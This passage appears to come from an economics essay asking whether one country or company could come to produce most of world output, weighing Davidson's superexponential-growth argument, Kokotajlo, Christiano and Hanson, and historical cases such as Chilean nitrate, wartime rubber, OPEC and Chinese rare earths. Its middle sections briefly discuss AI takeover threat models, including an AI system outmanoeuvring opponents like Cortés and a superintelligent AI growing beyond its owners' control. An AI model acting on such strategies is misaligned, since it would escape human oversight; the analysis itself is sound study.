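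Companies that passed the original GPT-4 had not necessarily reached the frontier, because OpenAI had kept improving its models. The ratings imply that users would have preferred its latest model to the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time. But OpenAI's closest rivals were also near the frontier. Users would have preferred its latest model to Google's best only about 55% of the time. OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which suggests that a company can keep its customers for a while after it loses its technical advantage.

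The natural monopoly argument would look wrong if training costs kept rising and the number of developers at the frontier still held steady or grew. It would look stronger if developers dropped out one after another because they could no longer pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital markets went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few firms took over, so a single year in which rivals catch up isn't enough to decide the question.

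### AI and the size of firms

AI could also help large firms in other industries. A common explanation for why no company has grown to run half an economy is that nobody at headquarters could know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, such as a shopkeeper who knows what the neighbours like. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and because it lets headquarters process far more of that data.

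Their model has a headquarters and N branches, each with a manager. Either headquarters or the managers can own the branches' assets. Managers who own their branch work harder to improve it, because they could still earn something from it if they fell out with headquarters. Headquarters can make the branches work together, but only as many as it can keep track of, K. Suppose that such coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and that a manager working alone could get a fraction α of the value available without it. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if:

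λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Take a chain of 100 shops whose managers could each get 20% of that value alone. If headquarters can keep track of only 25 shops, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8 before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. (Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.)

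Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They offer some early evidence from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. But this evidence concerns older information technology, and a chain can expand for many other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing.

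Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also move knowledge the other way, from headquarters to the branches, which might make independent ownership more practical. A small firm might use AI for legal or engineering work that only a large firm could once afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local judgement to remain valuable where situations are rare, communication is slow, or the law requires a human decision.

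They propose testing whether firms that adopt AI then centralize their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. If such firms gave local managers more freedom, or such industries split into smaller companies, that would be evidence against the theory. Even if the predictions came true, firms could grow much larger without any of them approaching half of world output. The theory would remove only one of the reasons to think a firm could not reach that share.

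### Who would receive the profits

The economics writer Noah Smith worries about how a lasting concentration of AI profits would affect the distribution of income. In a 2026 Noahpinion essay, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he describes AI as a business dominated by two giants, Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2025 he had thought it might become an important industry with low margins, like airlines or solar power. He changed his emphasis after AI agents that write software succeeded and Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking.

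Smith argues that buyers in a contest need a model at least as good as their opponent's. A bank whose attackers use the best model can't safely defend itself with the second best, so it will pay whatever the best one costs. He expects the same in financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention. In the dominant-firm model, this means the competitive fringe's cheaper AI models stop being substitutes, and the leading developers can charge far more than their costs. If AI also did much of the economy's work, a few people could end up with most of the purchasing power.

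Smith's worry depends on high profits as well as a high market share. If competition forced the two companies to sell at little more than cost, most of the gains would go to their customers, even if the two held the whole market. Falling margins at the leading developers would therefore be evidence against the worry, and so would banks successfully defending themselves with cheaper models. Smith says that Google and Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed, and that this could drive margins down.

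## The view that transformative AI would break the historical pattern

The arguments that majorities erode and the arguments that they last both depend on the economy growing by a few per cent a year. At that rate, rivals have years to copy a leader, and the leader has years to react. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work and changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might push growth well above that rate. If growth became fast enough, a country with a modest lead could come to produce nearly everything.

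Tom Davidson makes this case in a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, that is, come to produce more than everyone else combined through faster growth rather than conquest. His conclusions are tentative, and he devotes most of the essay to objections.

### How a lead could widen

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew by 2% a year, the ratio would be the same a century from now.

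Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't use it to produce more workers, at least not quickly. With AI and robots that did human work, it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Davidson expects this loop to cause superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates it with an equation:

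Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t periods, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.5:

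| Periods | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% | 2% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% | 10% | 0.91% |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 0.99% |

The follower is on the same path as the leader, but 100 periods behind. It reaches an output of 1 in period 100, while the leader had that output in period 0. The delay stays constant, but the leader's output grows by a larger amount each period, so the gap in output becomes enormous.

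Davidson gives a version with more familiar numbers. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3%, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years equal seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

The equation can't hold forever, because it makes the leader's output infinite in period 100. Davidson expects growth to stop at some limit set by technology. His argument only requires that, before then, output doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 41% a year. He thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible.

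### Trade and self-sufficiency

The table assumes that each country grows alone. But countries that trade supply one another with what they need to grow, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it starts with an output of 1 and refuses to trade, while the other countries start with a combined output of 3 and trade with one another. With the same value of k, after 30 periods the others produce 30 and the United States produces 1.4, so its share falls from 25% to less than 5%. This is why Davidson treats half of world output as a threshold.

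Davidson thinks the leading country in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as he estimates Britain's did between 1500 and 1900, the United States would have over 70% of the total. The same relative growth would give China two-thirds. A bloc could reach a majority sooner, since the shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. On these rounded figures, the bloc would lose its majority if any one member left, though other allies such as South Korea could join.

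The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and other countries would need a long time to learn to build them. Davidson supposes that if the leader suddenly stopped trading, every country's output might fall to a third of its former level. He still thinks a leader might accept this, because it would recover quickly. If its output doubled every year, it would return to its former level in about 19 months, and if output doubled every week, in 11 days. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw gradually, which Davidson considers especially plausible.

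This answer works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only a third because they can still trade among themselves. The leader's share falls to 43%, below the threshold. A leader would therefore need its own substitutes for the most important foreign suppliers before breaking with them.

### Copying by other countries

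Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, by trade, copying, migration or spying. Followers can start from a finished product or a published method instead of having to discover each technology themselves. Even a hint may be enough. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it released a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce. If a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

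The leader's own companies would also have good reason to spread the technology. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing a German manufacturer how to build robots with the machines it already has. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

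Both companies would gain from such a deal, and American GDP would rise. But other German firms would learn from it too, which would reduce America's share of future world output, and neither company would have to pay for that. For the US to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many sales that make Americans richer. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could succeed only through a large, deliberate effort to block diffusion.

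He doubts that the United States would make such an effort in ordinary circumstances, because its companies compete and many Americans would object to excluding other democracies. He can imagine a small group making the effort after a coup, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

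Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks diffusion would be too slow to matter. He argues that if AI in the leading country made progress 100 times faster than people can, engineers elsewhere would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replies that those engineers would have AI too, and he sees no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying.

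Much of this dispute is about access to the best models. A German manufacturer that could rent the best American model would have little trouble keeping up. But if six months of progress came to equal decades at today's pace, a manufacturer that had to use a model six months older might never catch up. Davidson accepts that copying might be too slow in that case, at least until the fastest period of AI progress ended and the German company could get a model about as good as the leader's.

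### Breakaway groups and resources in space

Members of a bloc might hesitate to outgrow the rest of the world because some of them could be outgrown next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing the others.

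Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. A single country's government can prevent half of the economy from breaking away. The members of an alliance might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that gave them a reason to exclude others but not one another. They might also find a way to use AI to make promises they couldn't break, or they might take the risk.

A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could still lose its lead after technology reached its limits, because other countries would continue to catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by seizing unowned resources, above all the Sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, it would keep that energy even after other countries had all learned to use the same technology.

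If the country took new resources in proportion to its output, it would keep its share but not increase it. To increase its share this way, it would need an advantage from going first that let it take, for example, 90% of the energy with 60% of output. Other countries would have good reason to resist, since they could foresee the result. Davidson leaves open whether the first country into space would have such an advantage.

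### Whether one company could do it

A company that outgrew the rest of the world economy would be far larger than any in history. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, but he describes how it might happen in two steps.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI). It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. By then AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

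But it would own very few of the world's factories and machines. Davidson puts the physical capital held by everyone else at roughly $400 trillion, which is four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would need machines that could build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. With slower doubling, the company falls far short:

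| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson originally thought the company would probably not succeed, because he had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI matched human abilities. He later added a note to the essay saying that he should have considered the time just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software until the gains run out. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

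This made success seem more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it. In the scenarios he considers most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital. Doubling that capital every month would produce only $16 trillion in six months, so the doubling time would also have to keep falling.

A company can keep its technology to itself more easily than a country can, because its managers can refuse any sale that would spread it, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms. But while acquiring enough industry to become a military power, the company would also have to prevent its own government from intervening.

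### How large a lead would be enough

Davidson wrote the essay because of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. An actor has this advantage if it is far enough ahead, in technology and other ways, "to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Davidson suggests that a country could gain it through growth alone, without threatening anyone.

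However, a large economy doesn't always bring power over other countries. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown the world might eventually develop a defence against nuclear weapons, but until then it could produce 90% of the world's output and still be unable to dominate a nuclear power. Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions, including whether other countries would go to war to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

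Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that an actor might also gain a decisive advantage long before it produced half of the world's output. He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that, at several times since industrialization began, a leading power 30 years ahead in technology could have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for example, might have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

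Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries. It would have its own secrets and everything others published, so it could stay ahead of each rival even if the rivals together discovered more. He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States did.

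Christiano replied that a project which refused to sell its technology would earn less than its rivals and could afford less compute. To have more compute than everyone else combined, it would already need to account for a large part of the world's spending. At that size it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated.

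In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew an important part of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would have to hoard 3,000 ideas.

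The leader could keep its lead if it made all of its own discoveries. But if nine-tenths of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would get those ideas too, and its lead in time would shrink greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The same reasoning applies to Davidson's equation, in which the follower stays exactly 100 periods behind because the two countries share nothing. If most new ideas reached both countries, the delay would shrink as growth accelerated, and the leader's share might not rise. Faster growth widens a country's or company's lead only if the leader makes a large part of its own progress and keeps it secret.

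Kokotajlo still thinks a company could gain a decisive advantage if it made about 30% of the most important progress at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also points out that the company wouldn't need to fight the US government if it could take control from within, through lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo argued that a conqueror doesn't need more resources than everyone else combined, and cited three examples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The Aztec capital had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with, but two years later he ruled Mexico.

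Kokotajlo attributes these victories to experience as well as to better ships, steel and horses. The invaders had learned from earlier conquests when to negotiate, when to break their word and how to turn local rulers against one another. He concludes that an AI system might likewise need only somewhat better technology and strategy than its opponents.

Critics objected that disease explained much of the Spanish success in the Americas, where people had no immunity to smallpox. By some estimates, smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. It had also killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war.

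Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no such help, and that Cortés had won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added that even if disease had reduced the two empires' strength by 90%, a small force would still have taken over a region about 1,000 times its size. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos and disruption", but he dropped this limit after reading several histories of the conquests.

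His arithmetic assumes that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its strength. It could easily lose more, because an army without commanders or food can't use the soldiers it has left. The comparison of numbers is also misleading, because Cortés won by leading a large coalition, made up mostly of local enemies of the Aztecs, rather than with a few hundred men alone.

Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the invaders succeeded, although he says that before he had heard of Afonso, he predicted that a third case existed. The conquests are reasonable evidence that a small group can gain political control by exploiting other people's divisions. They are much weaker evidence that one country or company could come to produce most of the world's output, since the conquerors took existing wealth and did not outproduce anyone.

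### Earlier accelerations of growth

The economist Robin Hanson also expects a dramatic acceleration, but he doesn't expect one country or company to capture it. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) lists perhaps four earlier shifts to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. According to his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during some 2 million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about every 230,000 years. Growth in the farming era was slow, but still far faster than that.

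If the pattern continues, Hanson expects another transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last about a decade, after which the world economy would double every few months instead of every 15 years. He expects many organizations to contribute, each a small part of the whole, as many farms and factories did in earlier transitions. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by one of his critics, quotes him as arguing that a single AI venture could overtake everyone else only if it kept its key innovation from other ventures during the explosive period and managed an enormous organization far better than people do today.

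Hanson's growth figures are world totals, so they don't show how evenly people shared the gains. Farming and industry did spread to most of the world, but slowly, and the first countries to industrialize became far richer than the rest before others caught up. The rise of our own species did not benefit the other human species, which died out. Based on this record, new methods of production will probably spread eventually, but a leader might need only a few years to gain control.

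*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past growth rates are relevant at all. Nobody would predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York from the length of earlier economic transitions, because the explosion has its own causes and speed. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI could similarly build its own productive economy, whatever the human economy looked like.

Hanson replied that his critic offered no other way to estimate how fast things would happen. He also objected that an AI system's superintelligence can't explain why its owners would fail to notice and control its growth before it became superintelligent. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he might change his view of intelligence if he saw single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Such an innovation could give its owner a sudden lead, whereas a series of small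 ones gives rivals many chances to catch up.

### What economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and members of the public. In each group, the median forecast for American GDP growth was 2.5% a year. Governments and businesses usually forecast slightly lower growth, about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

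Karger and colleagues also asked economists to forecast growth if AI progressed rapidly. In this scenario, by 2030 AI can do most mental and physical tasks better than people, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. At that rate output doubles in 20 years, whereas Davidson's argument requires it to double in two.

At this pace, a leading country would also have very little chance of outgrowing the world. Suppose the American economy, with a quarter of world output, grew by 3.5% a year while every other economy grew by 2.5%. It would need about 113 years to reach half of world output, and would have to keep growing faster than the others throughout.

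On average, the economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so doubts about AI itself are not the main reason for these forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. More impressive AI models alone would therefore not settle the question.

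The economists based their forecasts partly on past growth rates, the slow adoption of earlier technologies and possible shortages of infrastructure. These are sensible reasons for caution, but past technologies didn't let a country turn its output directly into more workers. The economists were also much less sure of their forecasts for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

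A rise in growth to 3.5% would fit the economists' forecast, but it could also be the start of Davidson's feedback loop. Observers could tell the two apart only by seeing whether growth levelled off or kept rising as AI and robots took over more of production.

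## How quickly new suppliers and substitutes appear

How long a majority share lasts depends partly on how quickly customers can find another supplier or manage without the product. A dominant seller has little time to profit from its position if this takes a year or two, but if it takes twenty, the seller may earn so much that losing its share matters little to it. If Davidson's argument about transformative AI is right, even short delays would matter, because a leader whose output doubled every year would grow fourfold in two years.

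The dominant-firm model doesn't specify how long buyers and rivals take to respond to a high price. The histories of nitrate, rubber, oil and rare earths give some idea. In each case, a war, a government or a cartel suddenly gave buyers a strong reason to look for other suppliers or substitutes.

### Chilean nitrate

Growing crops and making explosives both require nitrogen in a chemically combined, or fixed, form. In the late nineteenth century, most of the world's supply came from sodium nitrate, a salt mined in the Atacama Desert. Chile took the whole nitrate region from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). According to *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used worldwide in the 1890s and still had over half of world production in 1913, so it kept its majority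 for at least twenty years. It faced little competition from other mines because the only other deposits worth mining, in India, were small.

Chile's share was falling before anyone could make fixed nitrogen cheaply from air. Much of the early competition came from coking plants and gasworks, which recovered ammonia as a by-product of heating coal. The greater threat was the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure. Its first factory came only four years after its first demonstration, according to IFDC, a fertilizer research organization.

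| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1890s | Chile supplies almost 80% of the world's nitrogen |
| July 1909 | Fritz Haber makes ammonia from its elements in his laboratory |
| September 1913 | The chemical company BASF opens the first ammonia plant, at Oppau in Germany |
| 1914 | War cuts Germany off from Chile |
| 1916 | Chilean exports pass their pre-war level |
| About 1929 | Chile's share is down to roughly a quarter |
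| Early 1930s | Chile's share is below a tenth |

Germany bought a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and none from 1915. It could keep making explosives because BASF's process already worked and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had found a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid. By one account, Germany would otherwise have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915.

Countries that could still buy from Chile kept buying. The United States took 17% of Chile's exports in 1913 and 57% in 1918. Chile's share of world nitrogen probably fell below half during the war or soon after, but didn't fall to a quarter until about sixteen years after Oppau opened. The decline took this long partly because chemical companies outside Germany first had to learn how to build and run high-pressure plants. Chile's producers also cut their costs. The Guggenheims, an American mining family, introduced methods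 for refining poorer ore, which slowed the decline, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nitrate Industry*. The Great Depression then wiped out most of the remaining demand.

Chile never lost its lead in nitrate itself. According to the same entry, it produced 69% of the world's nitrate in the mid-1990s, presumably counting only natural nitrate. By then this majority gave Chile little market power, because most farmers used fertilizer made from synthetic ammonia.

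### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

Rubber trees grow best near the equator, and by the 1930s almost all natural rubber came from plantations in Southeast Asia. Japan captured most of these in early 1942 and held them by military force until it lost the war about three and a half years later. According to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026), the conquest cut the United States off from 97% of its rubber supply when it needed rubber for military tyres and many other uses.

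The United States had a stockpile of about 634,000 long tons of rubber in April 1942 (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms). That was less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's main lending agencies, had bought slowly because he was waiting for the price to fall. He also expected Latin America and other friendly regions to supply far more if shipments from Asia stopped. In the model's terms, he thought the fringe's supply was highly elastic.

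The United States signed agreements with 26 governments in Central and South America to buy all the rubber they could spare. Officials had predicted that the region would send 60,000 tons in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but it sent only 26,200 and 32,800. Planting more trees there could not quickly raise output, because a leaf blight killed them. Henry Ford's company tried to grow rubber in Brazil from 1928 until 1945, when it gave up after losing about $20 million.

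Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, can grow in the American Southwest but takes four years to mature. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower of the US Army recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of it, enough for about 71,000 tons of rubber a year. Congress didn't fund a large programme until March 1942, and growers ploughed up most of the crop before it yielded much rubber.

That left synthetic rubber. The main type, GR-S, consists of two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. PSLC, the Polymer Science Learning Center, gives the American output for each year:

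| Year | GR-S output (tons) | As a share of all the rubber Americans used in 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 0.5% |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 23% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 86% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 97% |

American factories replaced most of the lost supply in about two years. Chemists already understood how to make this kind of rubber, which Germany produced as Buna-S, and the government paid for the plants. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, the first butadiene unit at Institute, West Virginia, started production less than ten months after construction began, and the units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber took seven months.

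Field puts the cost of building the programme's 51 plants at $700 million. Running them cost about $2 million a day, so two years of operation brought the total to slightly over $2 billion, as much as the Manhattan Project cost. The programme made about 3 billion pounds of rubber during the war at an average cost of about 72 cents a pound, compared with no more than 20 cents for natural rubber before the war. The 72 cents includes the whole cost of the plants, although many remained useful afterwards. Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber before the war for $780 million.

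He also argues that the programme started too late. Jones cancelled an early version in February 1941, and nobody had begun building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Standard Oil of New Jersey had persuaded officials to make butadiene from petroleum by a method untested on a large scale. The three largest petroleum-based plants didn't start until 1944. Alcohol-based plants, which officials had added as a backup, made about three-quarters of the butadiene produced up to June 1944.

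Until the factories were running, Americans used much less rubber. Consumption fell by half in 1942, from 781,000 tons to 394,000. The Rubber Survey Committee, a government inquiry, recommended petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save tyres. Field thinks the shortage was one reason the Allies could not invade France in 1943.

The country still needed natural rubber even when it was making large amounts of synthetic rubber, because manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product. The natural stockpile was below 94,000 tons at the end of 1944, and Field believes it would have run out if the war had continued into 1946. This suggests that the owner of a resource may keep considerable power even when a substitute can do 90% of the same job.

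### OPEC and the oil price, 1973–1986

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of governments that try to agree on how much oil to produce. Its members pumped about 55% of the world's crude oil in 1973 and had pumped more than half since about 1970. They owned the largest fields where oil was cheap to produce. American output had recently passed its peak, so no country outside OPEC had much spare capacity.

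In October 1973 the Arab members of OPEC cut oil production and stopped selling to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. OPEC's official price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January. It rose again after the Iranian revolution in 1979 and the start of the Iran-Iraq War in 1980.

| | 1973 | 1979 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC's output (million barrels a day) | 31 | 31 | 16 |
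| Other countries' output | 25 | 32 | 38 |
| OPEC's share | 55% | 49% | 30% |
| Average price per barrel | $3 | $32 | $28 |

OPEC lost its majority of world oil output around 1978, about five years after the first price rise. Its members were still producing as much as before, but other countries had met nearly all the growth in demand. From 1979 to 1985, OPEC's output fell by 15 million barrels a day. Lower consumption accounts for about 9 million of that drop, and higher production elsewhere for about 6 million.

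Oil companies had found the most important new fields before the price rose. They discovered Alaska's Prudhoe Bay in 1968 and the Forties field in the North Sea in 1970. Forties began producing in 1975, and Alaskan oil reached the market in 1977 after workers built a pipeline across the state. Mexico also became a large exporter. If companies had begun exploring only in 1973, OPEC would probably have kept its majority for several more years.

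Saving oil took time because people had to replace cars, boilers and power stations. A 1975 law required American carmakers to raise the average fuel economy of their new cars to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, roughly double the 1974 figure. Power companies switched from oil to coal, gas and nuclear energy. Many of these savings were permanent, since a company that has built a nuclear power station will keep running it even if oil gets cheaper.

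Saudi Arabia tried to hold the oil price up by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day to about 3.5 million. In late 1985, twelve years after the first price rise, it gave up and began to sell more, and the average price fell to about $14 in 1986.

Yet losing the majority didn't leave OPEC's members poorer than before. At the average prices in the table, their output was worth $93 million a day in 1973 and $448 million a day in 1985, double the earlier value after adjusting for inflation. This fits Stigler's point that a dominant seller can gain by charging a high price and losing share, although OPEC's members probably didn't plan this.

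OPEC never recovered its majority of world crude production. It produced 28 million barrels a day in 2025, or 35% of the total, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). The United Arab Emirates left OPEC on 1 May 2026, reducing its membership to 11. Without the Emirates, OPEC's share in 2025 would have been 31%. OPEC+, a looser group that includes Russia, had 46% with the Emirates and would have had about 42% without them. These figures predate the conflict in Iran and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026, which reduced output across the region.

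### China's rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Their most valuable use is in strong permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and missiles. China has mined most of the world's supply since the 1990s, and nearly all of it in 2010. Chinese producers had low labour costs and faced lax environmental rules, and the country's biggest rare-earth mine also sold iron ore, which helped cover its fixed costs.

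In September 2010 Japan's coast guard detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim. Chinese customs then halted rare-earth shipments to Japan, which bought close to 90% of its supply from China, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 briefing on American dependence on Chinese rare earths. China's government denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese customs records show no obvious decline in deliveries. Practice seems to have varied among Chinese customs houses. Japan released the captain within weeks, which may have been China's immediate aim, but China gained nothing in the dispute over the islands.

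The scare coincided with a large price rise. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risk of demand destruction* reports that the price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Adamas notes that the rise had begun months before the dispute and had several causes. China had also been reducing its export quotas for all buyers.

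Japanese manufacturers coped better than these prices suggest. Users need only small quantities of rare earths, so a company could store enough to last a long time, and smugglers could move a significant part of Japan's normal imports in a single small ship. One Japanese company held a year's worth of magnet-making waste that it could have recycled. Its customers asked it to build up a second year's worth rather than use this reserve. Magnet makers also found ways to use less dysprosium. According to the IEA, Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that China's restrictions also led industries outside China that used rare earths to innovate, perhaps enough to leave them better off.

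Companies also began mining outside China. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, and the Australian company Lynas opened a mine at home and a refinery in Malaysia. But prices fell back after 2011, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, the year China abolished its export quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders. Mountain Pass later reopened under a new owner, MP Materials, but for years it sent its ore to China for processing.

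The pressure on Japan faded within a couple of years, but China kept its majority. High prices attracted rivals, but prices then fell, ruining one rival and nearly ruining another before they could build complete supply chains.

### Export licences in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 China had lost much of its share of mining but almost none of its share of the later stages. Refiners separate the mixed ore into individual rare earths, and other companies turn these into metals, alloys and finally magnets. The IEA compared China's share of each stage with what other countries' existing producers could supply in 2035, including their planned expansions:

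| Stage | China's share in 2024 | Share of demand outside China that existing producers elsewhere could meet in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | Well below 20% |

The mining figure covers only the rare earths used in magnets. Johnston's higher figure of 69% is for all rare earths in 2025. China's share of magnets had risen from about 50% in 2005.

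In April 2025 China retaliated against new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or briefly closed factories. China then granted more licences and exports recovered, but magnets made outside China still cost significantly more.

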